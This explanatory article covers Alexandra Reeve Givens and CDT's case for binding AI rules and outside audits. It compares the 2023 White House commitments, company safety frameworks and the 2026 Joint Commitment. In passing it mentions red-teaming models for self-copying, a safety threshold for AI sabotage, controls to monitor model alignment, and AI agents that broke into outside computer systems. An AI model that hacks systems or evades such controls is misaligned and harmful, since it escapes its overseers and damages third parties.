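# Alexandra Reeve Givens on voluntary AI company commitments and industry self-governance

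## Givens, CDT and the promises AI companies have made

Alexandra Reeve Givens is a lawyer who has been president and chief executive of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) since 2020. CDT is a Washington nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in digital technology. Givens has a law degree from Columbia University. She practiced as a litigator in New York, served as the US Senate Judiciary Committee's chief counsel for intellectual property and antitrust, and then became the founding director of a technology law institute at Georgetown University. She has testified in Congress several times, according to Stand Together's speaker biography, *Alexandra Givens*.

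Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made public promises about how they will test, secure and release them, some to the White House and others in their own policies. People in US technology policy, including CDT, disagree about whether such promises are enough without a law behind them. CDT both presses technology firms to improve their practices and works with them, according to another of Givens's biographies, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Alexandra Givens*.

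### Who pays for CDT

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) publishes its income by source and its donors by size of gift. Its *Financials* page lists 2024 US income of $10.5 million, based on unaudited figures. Foundations supplied 56 percent of that, corporations 24 percent (about $2.5 million), and events 10 percent.

AI developers are among CDT's donors. In 2024, Google and Meta each gave at least $500,000, Amazon and Microsoft at least $100,000 each, OpenAI at least $50,000 and Anthropic at least $10,000. These six and the startup Inflection were the first seven companies to sign the 2023 White House commitments. Salesforce, Cohere and IBM, which signed later, also donated. CDT lists donations only in ranges, so the companies' exact share can't be calculated from the list, but the minimums for the six add up to $1.26 million, or about 12 percent of CDT's income for the year.

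Well before the present debate over AI, and before Givens arrived, people raised the concern that CDT would go easy on companies that helped pay its staff. The Washington Free Beacon's *Consumer Watchdog Took Millions From Google, Quiet on Privacy Concerns*, which appears to date from 2016, reported that Google had given CDT $2.5 million between 2010 and 2014, more than double the sum from any other company. CDT had meanwhile stayed out of a dispute over whether federal privacy rules for cable companies should also apply to Google's planned television box. Anne Weismann, who ran a corporate ethics group called the Campaign for Accountability, said Google's giving "tempers potential criticism." CDT's spokesman, Brian Wesolowski, replied that its "advocacy agenda is not tied to any contributions" and that its work at the communications regulator was then focused on a different privacy proceeding.

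Weismann's group also had backers with their own interests. Fortune (2016) reported that Oracle, then in a bitter lawsuit with Google, had confirmed helping to fund the group's project on Google's influence. Two Australian academics, Goldenfein and Mann, make a more detached version of the objection. They traced both direct payments and class-action settlement money from large technology companies to digital rights groups, and found long-term financial relationships that, in their view, make it hard to tell where the two sides' interests diverge. Their notes list a $200,000 payment to CDT from the Digital Trust Foundation, which distributed settlement money. Such a payment shows a tie between donor and recipient, but not whether the recipient changed any position because of it.

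CDT now says on its financial page that supporters have "no influence or control" over its projects or priorities. Its donation page, *Our Work Has Never Been More Important*, has a similar statement that extends to "company oversight." Both statements are CDT's own assurances. Outside auditors have checked its accounts, but that doesn't establish its independence. The donor list is more useful because readers can compare what CDT says about a company with what that company gave.

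### The 2023 White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, President Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce voluntary promises. The fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023), lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), contains eight promises under three headings.

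In the safety commitments, the companies promised to have their own staff and independent experts "red-team" their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behavior. The testers were to check whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons or with cyberattacks, whether it could copy itself, and whether it showed bias or discrimination, among other things. The companies also promised to work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments.

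Under the security heading, the companies promised to protect the weights of unreleased models and to reward outsiders who find and report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. To protect them, the companies agreed to give access only to staff whose jobs require it and to set up programs for detecting insider threats.

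The remaining four promises come under trust:

- to build watermarks or similar markers so that people can recognize AI-generated sound and images (text is not included);
- to publish a report on every significant new model within scope, covering the safety tests, the model's limitations, its effects on fairness and the results of adversarial testing;
- to prioritize research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
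- to develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

These promises differ widely in how easily an outsider could catch a company breaking them. Anyone can see that a report on a new model is missing. The promise on weights is fairly specific, but only the company can see who has access to them. This is information asymmetry, the gap between what a developer knows about its system and what customers, regulators and the public can find out. The White House set no budget, date or measure for research on societal risks, so it is hard to say what would count as a breach.

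Eight more companies joined on September 12, 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

Two clauses limit these promises. The first concerns scope. In the July text, a promise that mentions particular models covers only generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier," with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 marking that frontier. This excluded every model then on the market and any later model that was no stronger, however many people used it. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models more powerful than the signing company's own best. It also mentions the different roles that companies play in developing AI, which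 suggests a reason for the change. A firm such as Adobe or Salesforce might never build anything stronger than GPT-4, and most of its promises would then have applied to nothing under the July wording.

In the other clause, the companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. The clause does not specify whose regulations count or who decides whether the issues are the same, so a company could argue that a state or European law had already released it. The Biden White House did not present the commitments as permanent, describing them in the July document as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations."

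Neither version contains a penalty for breach or appoints an auditor. The independent experts in the red-teaming promise help a company test its models, but they have no mandate to report on whether it keeps its promises. Some promises may still be legally enforceable. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, points to Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. The commission, the US consumer protection agency, has previously treated a company's failure to keep certain public promises as a violation. But the agency would have to choose to act, and it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to "invest in" or "prioritize" something.

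People close to the deal had modest expectations for it. Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection, called it a "small but positive first step," according to VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*. Paul Scharre, commenting for the security think tank CNAS (2023), thought it was a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation.

### How a company safety framework works

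Two months after the White House event, Anthropic made a different kind of promise by publishing the first company safety framework. In such a framework, an AI developer sets its own rules for testing its models and for responding if they prove dangerous. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

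The developer names capabilities that could lead to very serious harm, describes the level at which each becomes dangerous, and tests its models against those levels. If a model reaches one, or if the tests cannot rule it out, the developer applies safeguards it set out in advance. The developer also judges whether the tests were good enough and whether the safeguards are working, and it can revise the whole document when it likes.

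Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has four such thresholds. The most concrete one covers known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic's planned safeguards include automated filters on dangerous requests, access controls, red-teaming and bounties for people who find ways around the filters. Two other thresholds cover novel chemical and biological weapons, and AI systems in sensitive positions that could carry out sabotage.

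The fourth concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic will consider it met if the company determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons probably connected with automation. Its plan for that point includes ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work, and published risk reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert.

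Alongside its own plans, Anthropic lists stricter measures that it thinks the whole industry should take, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." This is a retreat from the previous version of its policy, in which it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops to add protections while others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace. The policy now also requires a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments."

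Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop the stricter promise divided people who follow these policies closely. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. Anthropic did not need a regulator's consent to make the change, because companies set their own safety frameworks. It calls the policy a "living document," and its changelog shows nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some revisions are small, such as the textual changes of April 2, which Anthropic described as minor clarifications after readers found the wording unclear.

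OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels. "High" covers capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" covers those that could open new ones. In a 2025 revision, which it explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI moved the risk of AI persuasion from the framework to other policies. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had yet to release. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. The framework can therefore lead a developer to quickly publish an awkward finding about its own product, but OpenAI had also written the threshold, run the internal tests and made the judgment.

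### Four arrangements

A company safety framework and a pledge to the White House are both voluntary, but they work differently. People in the same debate also constantly discuss law and voluntary technical standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What follows a breach |
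|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company, which can also amend it | The company, with any outside reviewer its policy provides for | Public criticism; possible action over a deceptive promise |
| Pledge brokered by government, such as the 2023 White House commitments | Government and companies together | No appointed checker; outsiders can compare the promises with what they see | Public criticism; possible action over a deceptive promise |
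| Voluntary technical standard, such as NIST's framework | A standards body or agency | The adopting company, or an assessor it hires | Usually no legal penalty, unless a contract or law refers to the standard |
| Law, such as the EU AI Act | A legislature, often with a regulator filling in detail | A regulator or court | Fines, orders or other legal sanctions |

Only a law is fully binding, because a regulator or court can enforce it. Under the other three arrangements, companies often self-certify, meaning they declare that they have met the standard with no outside check. Any of the four can include an independent audit, by a party the company does not control, if someone requires it or the company volunteers. One advantage of a government pledge over a company's own policy is that a signatory cannot quietly rewrite the shared text, although it can still ignore the text or withdraw. The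 "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," which six companies and the White House agreed to in September 2026, belongs in the same row of the table as the 2023 promises.

In practice, rules move from one row to another. The 2023 commitments pointed companies toward NIST's framework as a shared standard. According to GovAI, company safety frameworks later served as a foundation for binding rules in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic now addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. In its voluntary policy, it writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers, possibly through national regulation.

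## Givens's argument for binding rules and outside checks

On the day the White House announced the 2023 commitments, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy nonprofit, credited the Biden administration with trying to put safeguards on AI but said that voluntary promises were "not enough when it comes to Big Tech" (EPIC, 2023). No comparable statement from that summer by Givens or the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) has been found. CDT's *The Summer of AI* (2023), a newsletter sent in August, lists six pieces of AI work from the previous month, including advice on Biden's planned executive order, but does not mention the commitments. The omission does not show whether CDT approved of them, so Givens's view has to be inferred from what she said before and after the announcement.

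Nine days before the announcement, Givens and other civil rights and consumer advocates met Vice President Kamala Harris. Givens opened her remarks, in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT CEO Joins Vice President Harris Roundtable on AI, Civil Rights* (2023), by warning that attention to generative AI, or to "the long term risks of highly capable models," might distract the government from harm that AI was already doing to Americans. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so they would not have applied to most of the systems she had in mind.

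She also wanted the administration to start influencing companies immediately so that the government would not be "playing catch-up." She said legislation would be important, but agencies could already issue guidance and bring enforcement cases in their own sectors, perhaps with support from a task force and shared technical staff and tools. They could refuse to buy any AI tool without a rigorous assessment of its safety, effectiveness, discrimination and privacy risks. They could also require organizations that receive federal money to show how they comply with civil rights law. None of these measures depends on a company's goodwill, and most need no new statute.

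That summer she also told The Atlantic, in a quotation CDT's newsletter reprinted, that there was "extraordinary information asymmetry" between technology companies and everyone else. The government could compel companies to disclose how they trained their programs, the software's limits and how they had reduced possible harms. The companies made a similar promise to the White House in July, but it was voluntary.

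### The Senate statement

Givens made her fullest argument on October 24, 2023, at a Senate forum on AI and innovation. In *Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens*, Givens (2023) argued that someone deciding whether to use a generative AI tool has to rely on the company's "hard-to-judge assertions" about accuracy, bias, privacy and security. She added that the company has more information and power than the customer, and that the technology changes quickly. She therefore concluded that legislation had to set baseline standards if people were to trust AI.

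Givens thought that much of the work of deciding what the standards should contain was done. NIST's framework and the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* had converged on a few expectations: AI systems should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination, protect privacy, provide notice, explanation and accountability, and offer a human alternative where appropriate. Neither document was binding, so she was treating voluntary standards as a basis for law. But people who agree that a system should be "effective" can still disagree about how much testing proves it, and a legislature would have to settle that.

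Next, she asked Congress to write risk management into law. Companies that design or deploy AI would have to analyze how it works, account for its risks and document what they did to reduce them. In her view any normal business should do this anyway, but a legal duty would "ensure a level playing field." She did not explain how, but the likely reason is that testing costs money and customers who cannot tell a well-tested product from an untested one will not pay extra for it, so a careful company has a cost that its rivals avoid. Anthropic later gave a related reason for declining to follow its strictest safety measures alone.

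In her last step, Givens warned Congress against weak laws that let companies "simply self-certify compliance with a vague set of standards" that fail to address the real risks. She objected both to companies judging their own compliance and to standards that require too little. Each problem makes the other worse. A company can truthfully certify that it meets a standard that requires almost nothing. Her phrase "auditing/impact assessments" suggests that Congress could choose either, and a company can carry out an impact assessment itself. She did not say that every assessment needs an outside auditor. She was firmer that the results should go to the businesses that deploy a system, the people who use it or are subject to it, the public and regulators.

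### The small business and the hiring tool

Givens gave the senators the example of a small business owner considering an automated hiring tool. The owner has "no meaningful rubric or visibility" for judging whether the tool discriminates. A bad choice could lead to a lawsuit, damage to the firm's reputation and the loss of good employees.

If the vendor advertised that it had tested the tool for bias, the owner would need to know which people it used for the test. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, gave a similar example in *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), in which an employer might need to know whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants and how the developer guarded against bias. The agency also noted that developers may not know where customers will use their products, and may make inaccurate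 claims as a result. An honest vendor can therefore make a claim that is wrong for this particular business.

The owner cannot easily find out by watching the results either. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report from CDT's AI Governance Lab, says that employment tests for discrimination generally compare the rates at which a tool or employer selects different groups and look for a ratio below 80 percent. If ten men and ten women apply and the tool picks four men and three women, the ratio is 75 percent, which is below the threshold, but one more woman would have raised it to 100. With so few applicants, nobody could tell bias from chance. A vendor that has screened thousands of people for many employers could, as could an auditor with access to the vendor's data.

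New York City's Local Law 144 already requires a version of this calculation. Companies must commission an audit that measures how a hiring tool's selection or scoring rates differ between demographic groups. Bogen describes the law as one of the first concrete rules to require independent audits of algorithms. Givens's business owner could use such figures to compare vendors, although they would not show whether a tool picks good employees.

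### What she would make binding

The October statement asks Congress for four kinds of legal duty:

- **Audits or impact assessments.** Developers and deployers would assess their systems during development and again, on an ongoing basis, in the setting where people use them.
- **A ban on discrimination by AI systems.** Testing and explanation duties would go with it, so that people could discover discrimination and assert their rights.
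- **Privacy and data security protections.** Givens preferred a comprehensive privacy law, but wanted any AI legislation to contain at least the core protections, especially for sensitive data.
- **Laws for particular high-risk uses.** Her examples were the biosecurity and national security risks of "emergent frontier models," and fraud and extortion with faked audio and video.

The reference to frontier models shows that her July warning was about the balance of attention. She took the models' dangers seriously enough to want a law about them, but such a law was one example within a longer program. A week earlier, CDT and almost 90 other public interest groups had written to Congress urging action on the harms AI was already causing.

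In the statement, Givens did not name an enforcement agency, propose penalties or say whether small companies should have lighter duties. But she asked for public money for methods of measuring and reducing AI harms, and wrote that nowhere was innovation "more urgently needed."

### Innovation and the cost of compliance

Givens had told Harris that choosing between acting on AI harms and supporting innovation was "a false choice," and she made this the central message of her Senate statement. Her reasons are partly commercial. An AI system that fails or discriminates hurts the business or agency that relied on it as well as the people it judges. Buyers need confidence in a product before they adopt it, and common standards can provide some of that confidence.

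This is a good argument that some safety work pays for itself, but it does not show that every rule would. She did not estimate the cost of compliance in either text. CDT's own research has some evidence on the other side. Bogen writes that bringing in outside experts to attack and test a system can be expensive, and that while well-funded organizations may be able to pay, smaller ones face harder choices. Vice President JD Vance made a broader version of this point at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, saying that restricting AI's development would "unfairly benefit incumbents," according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement as "Atlantic rift" on regulation grows*. A law could make competition fairer between careful and careless companies and still favor large ones.

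Givens wanted Congress to combine regulation with research funding to help "companies of all sizes" meet the requirements. Cheaper and better tests would lower compliance costs for every company, although companies would have to comply with the law while researchers were still developing the tests.

Her example of the small business owner with the hiring tool raises a harder problem, because the owner is a deployer and Givens wanted deployers as well as developers to assess their systems. If Congress required a full study from every business that screens applicants with software, it would burden the person she wanted to protect. Congress could instead put most of the work on the vendor, whose one study would serve many customers, and ask employers only for data on their own results. She did not specify in the statement how to divide this work. Her "false choice" argument is more convincing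 as a claim about well-designed rules than about regulation in general.

### An illustration: the promise to report a model's limits

The July 2023 promise to report publicly on significant new models illustrates how a voluntary promise differs from the kind of rule Givens supports. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that this promise also meant stating the uses for which a system is or is not appropriate. The right-hand column below applies the conditions in Givens's Senate statement to the promise as an illustration; she has not redrafted it herself.

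| | The July 2023 promise | With Givens's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | New models stronger than the frontier of the time | AI tools generally, with further rules for high-risk uses |
| Contents | Capabilities, limits, suitable uses, effects on fairness | The same, with a record of what the company did about each risk |
| Timing | When the company releases a model | During development and repeatedly in use |
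| Who must be able to understand it | The public | Deployers, users, people subject to the system, the public and regulators |
| Consequence of a breach | Criticism, or possibly a case over a deceptive promise | A legal penalty, which Congress would have to define |

Suppose a developer keeps its promise by accurately reporting that its model can show bias and should not rank job applicants without further testing. Another company then builds a hiring tool on the model and sells it to the small business owner. Under the 2023 text, that company has no duty to pass on the warning or run the further tests. Givens's conditions would require it to assess the hiring tool, tell the owner what it found, and reassess the tool once real applicants were using it.

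Even under Givens's conditions, a company could write a long, vague report and call it complete unless the law specified what to measure and someone competent checked the results.

### What makes an audit independent and useful

CDT's researchers have examined this question in more detail in their published work than Givens has in her own statements. People in the field usually classify audits by whether the company, a contractor it hires, or an outsider conducts them. Bogen considers these labels too coarse. She asks whether the company controls which systems the auditor examines and which questions the auditor may ask, whether the findings become public, and whether the auditor hopes for more work from the same company or others like it.

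Two audits of hiring software show why such details matter. HireVue, which sold assessments based on video interviews, hired the auditing firm ORCAA. HireVue made readers accept a legal agreement before they could see the report, which did not disclose how much HireVue had influenced ORCAA's description of its findings. Another hiring company, pymetrics, worked with academic researchers, who published their contract, audit plan and budget. The company paid their university through a research grant before they delivered any results, and the contract barred it from editing or suppressing the findings, except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticized the arrangement for apparent conflicts of interest. Each audit also examined only a particular system against criteria fixed in advance.

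Bogen sees advantages in self-assessment: a company's staff can study a system before launch, speak candidly with the people who built it and leave records that outsiders can check later. But staff may choose the tests most likely to produce good results, and she cites research finding that companies often fail to act on bad results from their own evaluations. She concludes that internal work alone is unlikely to create lasting confidence that a company meets outside expectations. This supports the case against self-certification more firmly than anything in Givens's Senate statement, because it identifies how self-assessment goes wrong even when the standard is clear.

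More independence is not always better, however. Outsiders without access to internal documents or staff can miss important risks or misread test results. The company usually grants that access through a contract, which gives it some influence. Bogen proposes combining inside and outside work and sharing findings between the two. She also warns against mistaking cooperation for supervision. METR, a research organization that tests advanced models with their developers, has said that people should not regard this work as meaningful oversight.

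An audit must also measure the right thing. Narrow measurements can be very effective. The Gender Shades study compared facial analysis systems' error rates across genders and skin tones, and its researchers credit this approach with pushing three major providers to reduce the gaps substantially. But a narrow test can also miss the harm that matters, and companies can game a chosen metric. Agreeing on a method is difficult even with an independent monitor in place. At the lending company Upstart, the monitor and the company reached an impasse over how to treat statistical uncertainty when deciding whether an equally accurate but less discriminatory model existed.

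To reduce such problems, Bogen recommends that evaluators decide before running a test what result would be a concern, and that they disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version they examined. She also wants them to study systems in use, because measurements of a model by itself often have only "tenuous relationships" with what happens to people later. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, she explains that investigating a specific harm should ideally combine technical tests with attention to the people and institutions around the system. Givens's demand for repeated assessments in context rests on the same idea.

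A law requiring such audits would need enough qualified auditors. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a joint paper by CDT and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, considers how AI assurance, the work of checking AI systems, might develop into a profession. Accreditation and codes of practice could ease the worry that auditors will try to please their clients, but Bogen thinks much depends on what the codes require and whether anyone can enforce them. Voluntary standards for auditors would recreate the problem that the audits were meant to solve.

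### Her position since 2025

Givens has continued to make the same argument in public. After the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit, she called for robust safeguards and accountability. When AI helps decide who gets a job, a loan or government services, she told ITPro, "the stakes are too high to shrug off the risks." She had raised these everyday decisions with Harris, and a company safety framework focused on weapons and cyberattack capabilities would not cover them.

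In 2023 Givens had argued mainly from the position of a customer who cannot check a company's claims. By November 2026 she was making a more political argument, based on public distrust. When Hendrix (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*, asked her what would endure from that month's elections, she said people felt "deeply disempowered" and distrusted both institutions and the companies. They kept hearing that AI would transform the country while "lawmakers sit idly by" without providing "meaningful guardrails," she said, and they wanted governments to act.

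Public distrust gives politicians a reason to act, but it is weak evidence about which rules would work. In this answer, Givens described a demand for action without endorsing a particular bill. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, was more specific about the prospects in Congress. He told the same panel that the interest in regulation that followed ChatGPT had lasted about six months, and that the election might have created another opportunity, though a contested one.

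## The case for voluntary measures and how it compares with hers

Many defenders of voluntary measures want much of what Givens wants: companies that test their models and publish the results, and outsiders who can check them. They disagree with her about whether a law is the best way to achieve this and about how soon Congress should write one.

### Speed

Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar work at the Center for Data Innovation, part of the technology think tank ITIF. In July 2023 they welcomed the White House commitments as "soft law," meaning standards of conduct that no court enforces. They mainly argued that officials and companies can write and refine such standards much faster than a legislature can pass a statute. They wanted the administration to keep adjusting the commitments as the technology changed, and to encourage the European Union to avoid "heavy-handed regulations" such as its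 AI Act, then a proposal.

The history of the commitments suggests that voluntary measures can be changed quickly. The White House changed the scope clause in less than eight weeks, when it brought in companies that might never build a frontier model. Legislatures rarely amend a statute that quickly. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the AI policy writer Peter Wildeford adds that lawmakers would have to anticipate harms that researchers do not yet understand well and require safeguards that are still immature. He cites the National Environmental Policy Act as a cautionary example. Its full environmental reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects that would have helped the environment.

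Givens can partly answer this argument. Most of the steps she urged on Vice President Harris in 2023 rely on powers that agencies already have, so they do not have to wait for Congress either. Companies that are free to revise a promise can also weaken it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. But this leaves open how Congress would keep a law up to date. If it had written specific tests into a statute in 2023, companies might now be running tests that no longer suit their models. Congress could set a general duty and let an agency update the tests. Givens's reliance on NIST's framework fits that approach, although she did not name an agency to update them.

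### Compelled disclosure and the First Amendment

A law could also fail in court. Brandie Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, warned that the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to compel speech, might not allow Congress to make AI companies give information to outsiders. She cited *Washington Post v. McManus*, in which the court ruled that Maryland had violated online platforms' rights by requiring them to publish information about the political ads they carried. Nonnecke, who then directed a technology policy lab at the University of California, Berkeley, thought a law requiring AI companies to make data and models public could face the same challenge. Even if the law survived, the litigation could take a long time, and voluntary disclosure would avoid it.

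*McManus* is an imperfect comparison because the plaintiffs were newspapers and the case involved political advertising, which is among the speech the First Amendment protects most strongly. A hiring tool's error rates are facts about a commercial product, and courts have usually given governments more room to require that kind of disclosure. Nonnecke also overstated what the companies had promised. She wrote that they would invest in tools giving auditors and researchers access to data and models, but the White House text includes a promise to reward people who report flaws and no promise to invest in such tools.

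Much of Givens's program would avoid the problem because a ban on discrimination, a condition on government purchases, and a duty to assess a system and keep records do not require a company to publish anything. Her proposals for public assessment results and compulsory disclosure of training methods are the most open to challenge. Her arguments about uninformed customers and fair competition explain why disclosure would be useful, but they do not settle whether Congress can require it.

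Nonnecke acknowledged, against her own position, that companies have a financial incentive to write reports that make their systems look good. A voluntary report avoids a First Amendment dispute partly because the company decides what to put in it, but Givens's complaint about "hard-to-judge assertions" applies to that kind of report.

### From voluntary practice to law

Wildeford's main argument is that voluntary measures are often an early stage of regulation. In his account, early airlines adopted safety practices and technical standards through their industry associations that later became the basis for federal aviation rules. He expects AI to follow a similar path. Individual companies first write their own policies, then agree on broader goals with governments, and the practices that work become normal across the industry. If too few companies follow them, or they prove inadequate,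 a legislature can make them compulsory and add to them. By then it has evidence that they are workable.

Voluntary practices can also gain some legal force without a new statute. Wildeford notes that a court in a negligence case asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it often looks at what similar companies do. Once most developers run a certain safety test, one that skipped the test and caused harm would be easier to sue. This gives developers an incentive to run the test, but the injured party can sue only after suffering harm. Givens's small business owner would also have to prove what the vendor had neglected, and the vendor would hold most of the evidence.

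Wildeford is frank about where the comparison with aviation breaks down:

- Companies can back out. Google announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and it officially dropped that promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.
- Each company gains by cutting corners while its rivals are careful, so all of them may end up less careful than they would like to be.
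- Aviation had decades to learn from accidents. AI is changing much faster, and its worst failures might leave no chance to learn. After the Austin Dam collapse killed 78 people in 1911, Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law, but he points out that nobody could legislate after a disaster that killed everyone.

He concludes that voluntary commitments are a good start but will probably have to become binding.

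His position is therefore fairly close to that of Givens, who does not reject voluntary measures. She treated NIST's voluntary framework as a basis for law. In 2024 she also joined the AI Safety and Security Board, which advised the Department of Homeland Security on AI in critical infrastructure and included the heads of several AI companies. Her membership shows that she was willing to work with companies on guidance, but not that she thought guidance was enough.

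Wildeford and Givens differ mostly on when to regulate. Wildeford wrote in 2025 that governments should not rush to regulate what they do not understand. Givens had pointed senators to the principles that existing frameworks shared, but Wildeford wants evidence that particular practices work, which agreement on principles does not provide.

### From the 2023 promises to the June 2026 order

Wildeford's account depends on governments taking the last step. They may not, because a politician can cite a signed pledge as proof of action, and a company can cite it as a reason to wait. Events since 2023 give some support both to the hope that pledges lead to law and to the fear that they replace it.

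The Biden administration presented the 2023 White House commitments as a first step toward binding rules. Three months later, Biden signed an executive order on AI. *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?* (Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues, 2025) quotes his administration as saying that the order "establishes new standards for AI safety and security." The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and he did not need a vote in Congress because Congress had never passed it.

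California went further later that year with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, and the state attorney general can seek civil penalties if they do not. This is the clearest case of the path Wildeford describes, since the law built on company safety frameworks. It only partly meets Givens's conditions, because developers still write most of the rules in their frameworks. Those rules concern catastrophic risks, so the law does little for a business owner who wants to know whether a hiring tool discriminates.

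Washington's next step was also voluntary. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to certain frontier models up to thirty days before releasing them to other trusted partners, so that officials could review the models' cyber capabilities. According to *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, by Council on Foreign Relations fellows Ferren and Nguyen, the National Security Agency runs a classified process for deciding which models to cover, and a Treasury-led clearinghouse helps companies find and repair flaws in widely used software. The aim is to give defenders time to fix those flaws before attackers can use similar AI to exploit them. Trump had nearly signed a version with a ninety-day window in May, but withdrew it over concerns that the delay would hurt American companies competing with China.

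Nguyen says, much as Givens did in 2023, that only the companies that build frontier models can see what the models can do, so the government "cannot assess what it cannot see." Early access would give some of that information to a few officials with security clearances, but not to customers or the public, whom Givens also wanted to inform. Ferren expected companies to take part, "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later." If he is right, companies volunteer partly because they think a law might otherwise pass, and they would have less reason to keep a pledge if it removed that threat.

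### The 2026 Joint Commitment

On September 29, 2026, after a lunch at the White House, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." The leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign. AI agents had recently broken into outside computer systems, and several developers, Amodei most prominently, had called for a slower pace.

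The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and use. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and says the controls should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
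2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended."
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). The pledge does not specify who will conduct the outside evaluations, so each company picks and hires its own auditor. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society Policy Institute welcomed the pledge but said it lacked independence, both for this reason and because the companies had written the principles themselves. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher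 in Sydney, asked what other trillion-dollar industry "marks its own homework."

What the auditor checks matters as much as the auditor's independence. An audit of whether controls are operating as intended compares the company's conduct with its own intentions, so a developer with weak controls that work as designed could honestly pass. Common minimum standards would help, but the signatories had not set any when they signed.

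The companies added deadlines to their pledges on December 3, after meeting the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance. Stan points out that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for an auditor to finish. The companies signed quickly, as Castro and Omaar would have predicted, but took another two months to agree on these deadlines.

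### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the Joint Commitment "morally binding." Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that he told reporters the companies themselves were at stake if something went wrong and would be "policing each other." House Speaker Mike Johnson, standing with him, called the commitments voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way of enforcing them.

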